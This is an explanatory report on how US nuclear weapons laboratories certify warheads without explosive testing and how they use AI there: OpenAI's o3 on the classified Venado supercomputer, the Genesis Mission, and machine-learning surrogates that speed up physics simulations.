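# AI systems at US nuclear weapons laboratories and their use in weapon design

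## How are US nuclear weapons designed and maintained without test explosions?

The United States designs its nuclear warheads at three national laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The country has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. The laboratories judge whether a warhead would work from computer simulations, non-nuclear experiments, inspections of weapons in service, and the records of old tests. They have added artificial intelligence to these methods, first as machine-learning tools that speed up the simulations and now also as commercial AI models on classified supercomputers. How much AI can contribute depends on how these older methods work.

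### The agency, the laboratories and the plants

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that Congress set up in 2000. The military develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and sets requirements for the nuclear warheads they carry, while NNSA designs, makes and maintains those warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). NNSA has only about 2,000 federal staff. Contractors, most of them consortia of companies and universities, run its eight sites with about 59,000 employees, according to the Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). NNSA requested $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons, according to its administrator's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Testimony Statement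 of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026).

Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. According to GAO, most US warheads have two stages. The first, called the primary, is a hollow core, usually of plutonium, surrounded by explosive. The core is called the pit, and making pits is one of the slowest jobs in nuclear weapons work. The second stage may contain uranium, lithium and other materials, and a radiation case holds the two stages together. Sandia designs nearly everything else: the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, its power sources, and electronics that can survive radiation. It also fits the finished warhead to the missile or aircraft.

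Each type of warhead has one nuclear design laboratory, which is responsible for it throughout its service life. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads as its responsibility. Livermore is responsible for the B83 bomb and the W80 and W87 warheads. The two laboratories were rivals during the Cold War, and their rivalry is still useful because each reviews the other's work.

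Plants separate from the design laboratories mostly build the weapons. Kansas City makes the non-nuclear components, Y-12 in Tennessee makes the uranium and lithium parts of the second stage, and Savannah River in South Carolina handles tritium, a gas that needs regular replacement because it decays. Pantex in Texas makes the high-explosive parts and assembles the weapon. Los Alamos is the exception, a design laboratory that also makes pits and detonators.

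Components move from design to production one at a time. Joint teams of designers and plant engineers take each part through a baseline design review and later a final design review. After the plant shows that it can make the part to specification, the design laboratory signs a formal release and the plant produces the first acceptable part. In September 2025, Y-12 finished the first certified second-stage assembly for the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report for fiscal 2025. If a part looks fine in simulation but proves too hard to manufacture, it goes back to the designers. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, acknowledges in a chapter of *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), edited by Brad Roberts, that the process is still mostly paper-based.

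### The end of explosive testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, more than half of the world's total. During those decades, designers could, within limits, try new ideas in test explosions. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing in 1992. President Clinton extended it in 1993, and no president since has ended it.

In 1996 Clinton also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty has never come into force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In total, 179 states have ratified it, according to the Korea Times article *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48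 in 1999, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025).

The treaty's monitoring network of more than 300 stations already operates and detected all six North Korean tests. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) explains that inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. The line between a banned test and a permitted experiment matters a great deal to the laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so experiments that stop short of one are allowed.

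The US halt on explosive testing rests mainly on policy, so a president could reverse it. President Trump has threatened to do so, but his fiscal 2027 budget request contains no line item for explosive testing, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The chapter of federal law titled *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires NNSA to include test readiness in its yearly stockpile plan. In 2024, the Nevada site's stated readiness time was 36 months from a presidential order to an explosion.

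The stockpile stewardship programme replaced nuclear test explosions. Its premise is that the laboratories can stay confident in a warhead if they understand the physics well enough to calculate what it would do. Congress and successive administrations have argued on and off about whether that is sufficient, though the official conclusion every year so far has been that it is.

### From an old warhead to a letter to the president

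The work runs in a loop, and the easiest place to enter it is with a weapon that has spent decades in service.

Every year NNSA withdraws a sample of warheads of each type and takes them apart. Technicians look for corrosion, cracks, shrinking plastics, and chemical changes in the explosives. They test some components to destruction. They also rebuild some weapons with instruments in place of the nuclear parts, and the military flies these to check that the other parts work. Most of what inspectors find is harmless, but it is hard to tell which findings are not, because a warhead contains thousands of parts and nobody can detonate an aged one to check.

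If inspectors find that a component has slightly changed shape, the design laboratory has to work out how the change would affect the explosion. It uses a multiphysics code, a program that simulates several kinds of physics together. The program divides the weapon into a mesh of small cells and gives each cell a material, density, temperature and velocity. It then advances time in tiny steps, and at each step it calculates how the explosive burns, how the metals flow, how radiation carries energy, and what nuclear reactions occur. A run may need a very large number of steps. Because each process changes the conditions for the others, the program has to pass results among them before it takes the next step.

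The laboratories have done calculations of this kind since they were founded. In 1943, its first year, Los Alamos turned to IBM punch-card machines for its implosion calculations. The staff later staged a race between the machines and a team of people with desk calculators. The people kept up for two days, but on the third they began to tire and the machines pulled ahead.

A simulation code requires outside data on how materials behave, such as how much a metal compresses under a given pressure or how well a hot gas lets radiation through. It also requires measurements to check its results against. The archive of past tests is irreplaceable for this because it holds the only measurements of complete American weapons exploding. Parts of the archive are disorganized. Some of the department's old nuclear research survives as handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film, according to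 Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). The archive has also stopped growing. The detectors of the 1960s measured what designers then wanted to know, so a modern analyst who wants a different quantity can't get it from those tests.

New data come from experiments that reproduce one part of the explosion at a time.

Hydrodynamic tests study the start of a detonation. High explosive crushes a mock-up in which another material replaces the plutonium, so no chain reaction is possible. The force makes the solid metal flow like a liquid, and powerful X-ray machines photograph the inside as it collapses. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fired two major such tests in the spring of 2025 for the W87-1, a warhead now in development. The total number of explosive experiments in its containment building passed 200 that year.

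Subcritical experiments use real plutonium because no substitute behaves quite like it. Explosives compress the metal underground in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these experiments between the start of the moratorium and 2024, and NNSA planned at the time to reach about three a year by the end of the decade. NNSA is also building two new test beds, with completion expected between 2030 and 2033. GAO estimates their cost at roughly $3.3 billion. One test bed will use an accelerator as long as a football field, 1,000 feet underground, to take X-ray images of the plutonium as it moves.

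To study the hottest part of the process, the laboratories use the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. Its lasers compress a small capsule of fusion fuel, a technique called inertial confinement fusion, and for an instant create temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon. In December 2022 it became the first facility to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had delivered, producing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. The record Williams reported to Congress is 8.6 megajoules, about the energy of two kilograms of TNT, from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. The laboratories also use the radiation from these shots to test whether a warhead's components would survive a nearby nuclear blast.

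Each of these experiments reproduces only part of what happens in a nuclear test. Hydrodynamic experiments use a weapon's geometry but no plutonium, while subcritical experiments use plutonium in conditions that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The laser facility produces fusion, but in a capsule that looks nothing like a warhead. Only the simulation code combines all these processes, and its combined predictions can be checked only against data from past nuclear tests.

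The loop ends each year with written reports from the directors of the three laboratories on the weapons in their care, stating whether they need a nuclear test to resolve any doubt. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, writes a separate assessment. The secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the president with their own conclusions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed its thirtieth such cycle in fiscal 2025, which included a formal review by Livermore and Los Alamos of each other's weapons. The two laboratories have different codes and ways of thinking, so a mistake by one has a fair chance of showing up as a disagreement with the other.

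### Why designers trust a code, and how far

A simulation can produce a wrong answer, so engineers use two kinds of checks to decide whether to trust it. They keep the two separate because each catches different mistakes.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, not that they are the right equations. Programmers run the code on simplified problems with known exact solutions, such as a shock wave spreading from a point, and compare the results. They also make the mesh finer and measure how much the error shrinks. With a common type of method, halving the width of the cells should cut the error to a quarter, say from 4% to 1%. If it falls only to 2%, either the problem contains a feature that reduces the method's accuracy, such as a sharp shock, or the program has a bug.

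Finer meshes take much more computation. In three dimensions, halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work increases about sixteenfold. In one day El Capitan, the largest of the laboratories' supercomputers, can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems at standard resolution or 170 at high resolution. Much of the laboratories' interest in machine learning comes from this difference.

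Validation means checking whether the results match the real world. The team compares a calculation with an experiment, ideally one whose result they predicted before seeing the data, because a code with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any single result after the fact. Two errors in the code may cancel each other for one weapon and add up for the next. Designers in the testing era were comfortable with such adjustments because the next test was seldom very different from the last and would soon reveal any mistakes. Without tests to catch these mistakes, a large part of stewardship has been replacing the adjustments with physics that holds from one weapon to another.

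Budil writes, in a volume edited by Roberts, that models that pass these checks allow confident predictions even for configurations that nobody has physically tested. Any new design would have to rely on this claim. It is plausible for small departures from a tested weapon, where the record of stewardship supports it. It is harder to judge how far beyond that it holds, and most of the evidence is classified.

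Even a well-validated code gives a number with an error attached, so the laboratories compare the error with the room to spare. They take some quantity that must exceed a minimum for the weapon to work. The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate and that minimum. The uncertainty, U, is how far the estimate could reasonably be off. The figure of interest is the ratio:

M / U = (best estimate − required minimum) / uncertainty

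An invented example shows how it behaves. A component has to deliver at least 100 units of energy, and the best calculation gives 130. The margin is 30. Suppose the error has three sources: 8 units from imperfect material data, 8 from approximations in the physics and 4 from differences between one manufactured part and the next. If the three are independent, the usual rule is to square them, add them and take the square root:

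U = √(8² + 8² + 4²) = √144 = 12

M / U = 30 / 12 = 2.5

A ratio above 1 means that the component still works even if the best estimate is too high by the full uncertainty. A ratio of 2.5 looks comfortable, but one barely above 1 is a concern. As the component ages, inspectors might find a change that lowers the best estimate to 118. If the change is poorly understood, the uncertainty might also rise to 15, and the ratio would fall to 18 / 15, or 1.2, which is low enough to be a problem. The laboratory could replace the part to restore the margin, or do experiments to reduce the uncertainty. A better simulation can also help reduce the uncertainty, but it increases the margin only if it gives a higher best estimate.

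The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of U. If the three errors in the example all push in the same direction, they add up to 20 instead of 12, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5 without any change in the weapon. Someone has to judge which way of combining the errors is right. More seriously, U covers only the errors that people have thought of. An effect missing from both the code and the experiments used to check it adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty, however large it really is. This is one reason the laboratories put so much weight on staying close to what they once tested.

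### Maintaining, modifying and creating

How much the simulation has to carry depends on what the laboratory is trying to do.

To maintain a warhead, designers compare it with the version that was tested, which they know worked. They need to find out whether the changes since then, from aging or replaced parts, are big enough to matter. The simulation code only has to get the effect of a small change right, and errors that affect both versions equally cancel out.

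Weapon modifications vary widely in difficulty and extent. The W76-2, a version of an existing submarine warhead, and the B61-13 bomb were among the easier ones, and both used programmes already under way. The W80-4 reuses existing designs, with some modernised components and additional safety features. The W87-1, which will replace the W78 on land-based missiles, involves much more extensive changes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes it as the first modern warhead to be 100% newly manufactured, with new materials and production methods. The laboratory expects to certify it (formally judge that it will work as required) without a nuclear test.

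Every part of the W87-1 will be newly made, but its design descends from the W87-0, which the United States tested and has deployed for decades. The designers must show that new materials and manufacturing methods have not made the weapon too different from the W87-0. They rely on the codes much more for this than for an annual check-up, because many small changes can interact, but they can still compare the design with a tested weapon.

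If designers created a warhead whose nuclear parts had no close tested relative, they could still check the code against hydrodynamic shots, subcritical experiments and the archive of other weapons. But they would have no explosion of a similar design to compare with the final answer. In the example above, the best estimate might still be 130 and the calculation just as detailed, but a realistic uncertainty could be 35 instead of 12, which gives a ratio of about 0.86. The United States has put no warhead of this sort into service since testing ended. Even the W93, a future submarine warhead with its own designation, will use nuclear components based on designs already deployed or tested by the country, according to NNSA's public descriptions.

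In new weapon design, simulation is also used to search for designs. Maintaining a warhead involves examining one configuration, whereas a designer who is free to choose can simulate thousands of candidates and keep the promising ones, as Budil's chapter describes. Speed is much more useful in such a search, as are tools that can prepare the simulations and interpret the results. Showing that the chosen design would work is a separate task, however, and a faster search does not add any new test data.

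### The phases of a warhead programme

NNSA and the Pentagon take every warhead through a fixed series of phases. A new type goes through Phases 1 to 7. A warhead already in the stockpile is in Phase 6, so a programme to extend its life or modify it follows a parallel series numbered 6.1 to 6.6.

| New warhead | Existing warhead | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 6.1 | Concept assessment |
| Phase 2 | 6.2 | Feasibility study and choice among design options |
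| Phase 2A | 6.2A | Defining the chosen design in detail and estimating its cost |
| Phase 3 | 6.3 | Development engineering, in which teams design and test the parts |
| Phase 4 | 6.4 | Production engineering, which prepares the plants to make them |
| Phase 5 | 6.5 | Building the first warheads |
| Phase 6 | 6.6 | Full-scale production, then service in the stockpile |
| Phase 7 | | Retirement and dismantlement |

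People usually date a programme by its first production unit, the first warhead built to the standard required for service. This comes in Phase 5 or 6.5, well after most of the physics design is finished. During fiscal 2025, Livermore had the W80-5, for a sea-launched cruise missile, in Phase 6.2, the W87-1 in 6.3 and the W80-4 in 6.4. The W80-4 should reach its first production unit in September 2027 and the W87-1 in fiscal 2033. Williams expects W93 production to start in the mid-2030s, even as NNSA shifts its emphasis from stewardship to faster production.

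## Which AI models run at the laboratories, and what are they used for?

Much of the work in those phases is reading, calculating, writing code and filling in forms, and the laboratories have begun using commercial AI models for parts of it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3, which runs on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. Staff at all three weapons laboratories can use the model.

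### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories on January 30, 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the announcement in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration. Under the agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing power, would install o1 or another "o-series" model on Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

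OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory described the models' purpose slightly differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists work on disease, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics. It separately says that OpenAI will support the laboratories' nuclear security work, described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI promised to review the uses selectively and to have its own security-cleared researchers advise on safety. It did not mention warhead design or upkeep. Los Alamos (2025) said more plainly that the models were for national security research and that Venado would move to a classified network.

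Before the agreement, scientists across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI models regularly for hundreds of purposes, including designing new materials and algorithms for quantum computers. Los Alamos had also helped OpenAI test how well o1 reasons and whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. The agreement made it possible to use an OpenAI model on secret work.

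Customers normally use a commercial model over the internet, sending questions to a data centre and receiving answers back. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so the model has to be installed on the network itself. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's (2026) report for Vox, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the model weights of o3, the learned numbers that make up the model. They were guarded because anyone who has the weights can run the model. An installed copy also stays the same until someone brings a new one, and by late 2026 that version of o3 was about a year and a half old.

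Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August 2025, after scientists had used the new model for all kinds of research. But in May, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described the move as under way. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation there, said that the laboratory had always planned the move and that it happened quickly because of the pace of AI. The laboratory's dates are probably right, and it announced in August that the model was running.

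That announcement came on August 28. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, while NNSA's version of the statement (2025) referred only to the latest o-series models. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said it was the first time anyone had used OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado.

In December 2025 OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding on exchanging information and discussing later agreements for specific projects. The memorandum did not by itself put another model on a laboratory computer. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (OpenAI, 2025) confirmed that OpenAI's models on Venado were serving Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It also described an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from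 their own fields and graded the answers.

By late 2026 the news page of Los Alamos National Laboratory carried an article marking one year of the partnership, with a subheading about increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. "Super intelligence" is the Department of Energy's current name for AI and doesn't imply that a system is cleverer than any human. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), for instance, applies the term to software for designing enzymes and microchips. The plural "models" suggests that other models now run alongside o3 or have replaced it, though the headline and subheading don't name any.

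Neither the headline nor the subheading gives a figure for the increase. The most direct testimony about demand comes from Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos. He told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the model. This is his impression, not a measurement, but he runs the machines and would know if they were going unused. Staff type questions at their desktop computers, as they would with a public chatbot. Officials did not let the visiting reporter try the model.

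### Why Venado went behind the fence

In Venado's first year, researchers used it for open research on materials, DNA and the electricity grid. One team used it to run tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and to train models that predict the forces between atoms, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. When the machine moved to the secure network, several ongoing projects lost access to it.

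Bob Webster, then the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, gave the reason at the Nuclear Deterrence Summit, an industry conference, in January 2026. He said there are questions that nobody should ask an AI model on an open machine "because it might actually get the answer right" (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*).

Webster was describing a real problem with classification. A correct answer to a question about weapon design is secret even if the model worked it out from public information, so it should not be on an open machine. The question itself can also reveal what the designers are working on. And a model is more useful to weapons scientists if they can give it classified reports and code, which they can do only on a network cleared for that material. But Webster said "might". He was explaining a precaution, and he did not describe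 any case in which the model had solved a design problem.

o3 runs on a classified network but does not know everything the laboratory knows. Grider showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes that a robot fetches and reads, and told him that it held the world's nuclear information. Some of this information is so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical media instead of an accessible network. OpenAI had also finished training o3 before the briefcases arrived. Staff can give the model a secret document to read, but this does not change its weights, as training it on the archive would.

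Keating writes in Vox that information from the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests is now training data for AI, but doesn't specify which AI. It could be o3, but it could as easily be a surrogate model. The laboratories were training surrogates, fast statistical models that each imitate one slow simulation, long before they had a chatbot.

### Other companies and other networks

The laboratories also use language models outside their classified networks. Sandia gave its employees a tool called SandiaAI Chat in May 2024, eight months before the OpenAI agreement. Sandia was the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to provide such a tool, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2025). Employees may ask it questions involving "sensitive unclassified" information, which is not secret but which the government does not want to release. They could enter details of an internal personnel matter,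 for example, but not a warhead drawing.

An announcement that a weapons laboratory "uses AI" can refer to a public website, an internal tool, or a model on a classified machine. Only a model on a classified machine can be used directly in weapon design. In January 2025, Los Alamos mentioned hundreds of uses of OpenAI models, but these came before the Venado installation, and the examples it gave were civilian.

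In October 2026, a group that included Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium that supports Department of Energy research, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The credits are weak evidence of whose models weapon designers use, because computing credits usually buy time in a company's own data centre, while a classified installation needs hardware on site and model weights physically brought in.

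According to Wilden, NNSA's chief information officer, Jamie Wolff, told the January 2026 summit that AI was beginning to support complex missions on secure networks. Much of the discussion there was about what was still needed first: organised data, cybersecurity, formal approval of each system, trained staff and enough electricity. Commercial models may therefore take much longer to reach classified users than ordinary offices.

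The weapons programme used to be ahead of the commercial market in computing. Los Alamos scientists used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to test whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The laboratory built its own machine, MANIAC, in the early 1950s and installed a Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world, in 1976. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that with AI, the laboratory is not in the lead for the first time on a really big scale. It is adapting a product that a private company developed for commercial use.

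### The machines

| Machine | Laboratory | Hardware or capacity | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 3,480 Nvidia "superchips" | AI models and simulation | Running, on a classified network since 2025 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | Between one and two quintillion calculations a second on the standard ranking | Weapon simulation | Running |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips | One for weapons research, one for less sensitive science | In development, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 |

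Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado in 2024. The AI models run on 2,560 of its superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The other 920 superchips contain only ordinary processors. Los Alamos said in August 2025 that Venado ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers, and by the following spring it had fallen to 22nd.

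Vox gives Venado's speed as about 10 quintillion calculations a second, which makes sense only for arithmetic with short, rough numbers. Such numbers are accurate enough for AI models, and the same chips can process them many times faster than numbers with many digits. The standard ranking, which places Venado 22nd, uses arithmetic with many digits. On that measure, El Capitan, a far larger machine, performs less than two quintillion calculations a second.

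Multiphysics weapons codes usually need high-precision numbers because rounding errors can build up over many time steps. Language models need low-precision ones, so Venado is well suited to running o3 but much weaker than El Capitan for the big weapon simulations.

NNSA wants its next two machines, Mission and Vision, also from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to run both simulations and agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as codes. According to NNSA (2026), the first server with the new processor was due at Los Alamos in the summer of 2026 for testing, and the laboratory has since reported its arrival. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the machines would help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". The machines had not yet been built when he said this, and he did not specify which discoveries he meant.

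The timetable has probably slipped. In August 2025, Los Alamos was planning to add another AI machine, for basic science, in 2026, and Keating expected both Mission and Vision to debut in the summer of 2026. NNSA's dates of 2027 and 2028 are for full deployment, but the earlier dates may have been for the first working hardware, so the length of the delay is unclear. Until the new open-science machine is ready, the projects dropped from Venado need computing time elsewhere.

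The laboratory also has to replace its supercomputers, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, more often. Grider told Vox that they once lasted five or six years and now last three to five. He spends more time than he expected on power and water. Federal officials recently approved a large expansion of Los Alamos that includes another supercomputing complex, and critics say the plan does not account for its electricity and water use.

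### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' AI work now falls partly under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order gives the Department of Energy the job of building an AI platform for research with universities and companies, and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

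Published figures for the Genesis Mission's budget differ widely. Vox describes a $320 million initiative, while Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts it at $5 billion. The two figures may cover different things, such as initial funding and a total over several years. In October 2026 the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 projects that had moved on to a second phase, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis.

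Most of the projects the department has described are civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The October awards went to teams working on a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, the structure of RNA and underground heat, among other things. One award is for microchips that can survive high radiation, which would be useful in space and in particle physics, and which Sandia also needs for warheads.

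The weapons work is easier to see in the list of 26 challenges that the department published for the mission. Scientific American counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. Three deal with threats from outside:

- combining data from sensors, simulations and intelligence to detect a nuclear or radiological attack and respond to it
- speeding up nuclear forensics, which traces radioactive material from an incident or a weapon back to its source
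- searching satellite images and other data for signs that dangerous material is going where it should not.

The other four concern the US arsenal:

- searching the department's archive of weapons tests, classified experiments and old nuclear research, and processing new data as they arrive
- automating experiments, with a system that helps schedule them, steers them in real time and runs the diagnostics
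- planning safety at hazardous sites, with the aim of streamlining production
- tightening the handoff between the people who design weapons and the people who make them.

None of these uses involves asking an AI model to design a new warhead. The archive search comes closest to the physics of design, since designers check their codes against the old tests. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, has no doubt that the archive holds interesting things nobody has found. A search may well find a forgotten film or notebook, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody made.

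The handoff challenge has more to do with the schedule. To address it, NNSA began in 2023, before Genesis, to build what it calls a digital thread, a secure link between the requirements, models, simulations and factory data at its various sites. Sandia leads the work and is testing the thread on the W93, a future submarine warhead. According to Wilden, Los Alamos is under pressure to adopt the common tools or risk becoming a bottleneck. AI is of limited help with a handoff if the two sides keep their records in different formats or on paper, so the digital thread may matter as much as the choice of model.

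Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI in Boston, thinks the seven challenges are hard to separate from the other 19. He told Scientific American that better particle accelerators and factories have military uses whether or not anyone intends them. Livermore's fusion laser was an example well before Genesis, because the same shots serve energy research and weapons science.

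### From paperwork to weapon design

Officials have mentioned many uses of AI at the laboratories, some as current and others as hopes. The table lists them in order, from those furthest from weapon design to design itself.

| Use | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routine paperwork | In use | Wolff, January 2026 |
| Running facilities | In use | NNSA, August 2025; a physicist who operates the Los Alamos accelerator with AI |
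| Writing code | Hope | Grider, who would like the laboratory to get "out of the code business" |
| Searching the archive of old tests | Aim | Genesis challenge |
| Analysing diagnostic data and planning experiments | In use | NNSA, August 2025 |
| Studying how plutonium ages | Announced purpose of Venado | Los Alamos, August 2025 |
| Making components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture | Aim | Mike Lang, head of AI for national security at Los Alamos |
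| Finding safer high explosives | Aim | Lang |
| Optimising a warhead design | Not among the uses announced for Venado in 2025 | Statements by OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA |

The evidence for some of the entries marked "in use" is weaker than the label suggests. When Venado's new model went live, NNSA's acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, said that the agency was already analysing diagnostic data, optimising experimental designs and improving its facilities with AI. She was describing AI across NNSA, so she could have been referring to older machine-learning tools as easily as to o3. An "experimental design" is also the plan for an experiment, such as where to put the instruments and what conditions to try, rather than a weapon design.

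The August 2025 announcement described studies of plutonium aging as a future use of Venado. The pits in US warheads are decades old, and the laboratories need to know when they will have to be replaced. A language model could help by reading the literature or writing analysis software, and Venado could also simulate the metal without one. The announcement did not specify which of these uses the laboratory had in mind.

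Lang raised more ambitious ideas with Vox. He asked whether the laboratory could make an explosive that does nothing when dropped, or one without toxic ingredients, and whether it could make parts that are cheaper and safer to manufacture. A new explosive would change how a nuclear weapon's first stage behaves, because the explosive crushes the pit. Designers would have to repeat simulations and hydrodynamic tests to show that the margin was still large enough. AI might find a promising molecule quickly, but the laboratory would still have to certify the modified warhead.

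Grider told Keating that the laboratory can give a simulated weapon whatever "disease" it wants, such as a crack or a part that has changed shape, and blow it up a thousand different ways. These simulations require a multiphysics code, which o3 cannot replace, although o3 might help a scientist set up the thousand runs or interpret the results.

Elsewhere at Los Alamos, researchers use AI to propose new compounds and materials for testing, and chemists there use it to design targeted radiation treatments for cancer. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's AI office, hopes to connect the models to experimental facilities so that they can act on real equipment as well as on data. He notes that junior scientists have traditionally learned by doing the laborious tasks that AI now does faster, and he thinks the laboratory will have to train its next generation deliberately. The loss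 of that training is a particular worry in a field where nobody under about 50 has taken part in a nuclear test.

Of the models' possible uses, warhead design has the least public evidence. Webster's explanation of the move implies that weapons scientists wanted to ask the model sensitive questions. Some of those may well be about design, but he gave no examples.

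## How does machine learning speed up the physics simulations?

The laboratories still use surrogate models for much of their numerical work. These models are "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations and allow more design optimisation, according to the Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects Venado to make such simulations faster and more detailed. Neither the department nor the laboratory gives figures, and the weapons results are classified. The published numbers come from laser fusion and materials science, where researchers use the same methods on problems they can discuss openly.

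### Why the simulations take so long

A single run is slow because every time step involves so many coupled calculations, and each added dimension sharply increases the computing time. *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (Crilly, Moloney and colleagues, 2025) reports computing times for a fusion code at Imperial College London. A one-dimensional run, which treats the fuel capsule as perfectly round, takes about one core-hour (one processor core working for an hour). A two-dimensional run, which can show ripples growing on the capsule's surface, takes about 200 core-hours. Livermore's two-dimensional runs, which also include the metal cylinder around the capsule, take several days on several supercomputer nodes, according to *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion* (Humbird and Peterson, 2022).

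Designers also need a lot of runs. Trying ten values for each of eight adjustable inputs gives 100 million combinations. Each promising design also needs repeated runs with slightly different material data or manufacturing flaws to account for uncertainty. Working backwards from a measurement to its cause can take about a million evaluations, as Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiment*. A million one-hour runs, one after another, would take 114 years.

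### Building a surrogate, step by step

A surrogate model replaces most of those runs with quick estimates. Designers first choose which inputs to vary and a range for each. The Imperial College team chose eight inputs, five for the laser pulse and three for the capsule. They then spread sample points across the ranges as evenly as they could, because a surrogate has no data to base its estimates on where there are no samples.

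Next they run the full code at every sample point and store the inputs with the results. This step takes the most computing time, but the runs don't depend on one another, so a supercomputer can do many at once.

Designers train a neural network on the stored results to estimate the code's result from its inputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, over many passes through the data, to bring its estimates closer to the code's results. Designers hold back some runs to measure the error on cases the network was not trained on. Crilly and colleagues held back 40% at this stage. They also trained 25 networks on different random splits of the data and used the spread of the estimates, after some calibration, to measure uncertainty.

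A trained network takes a tiny fraction of a second per estimate, so designers can search through millions of candidates and run the full simulation code on only the best. This check is essential because the search tends to favor designs that the network overrates. If the estimates are slightly too high for some designs and too low for others, the design with the best predicted score is likely to be one whose estimate is too high.

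The designers add the checking runs to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat until the estimates and the checks agree. An ordinary program can run this loop unattended, and the Imperial team has published one. Language-model agents that operate such tools came later.

### What the saving amounts to

A hypothetical study that needs 100,000 evaluations, at 10 machine-hours each, would take 1,000,000 machine-hours with the full code. If 1,000 runs are enough to train a surrogate, the total falls to 10,000 machine-hours, plus a negligible amount for the surrogate itself. This is a hundredfold reduction, not counting the time needed to check the surrogate's answers.

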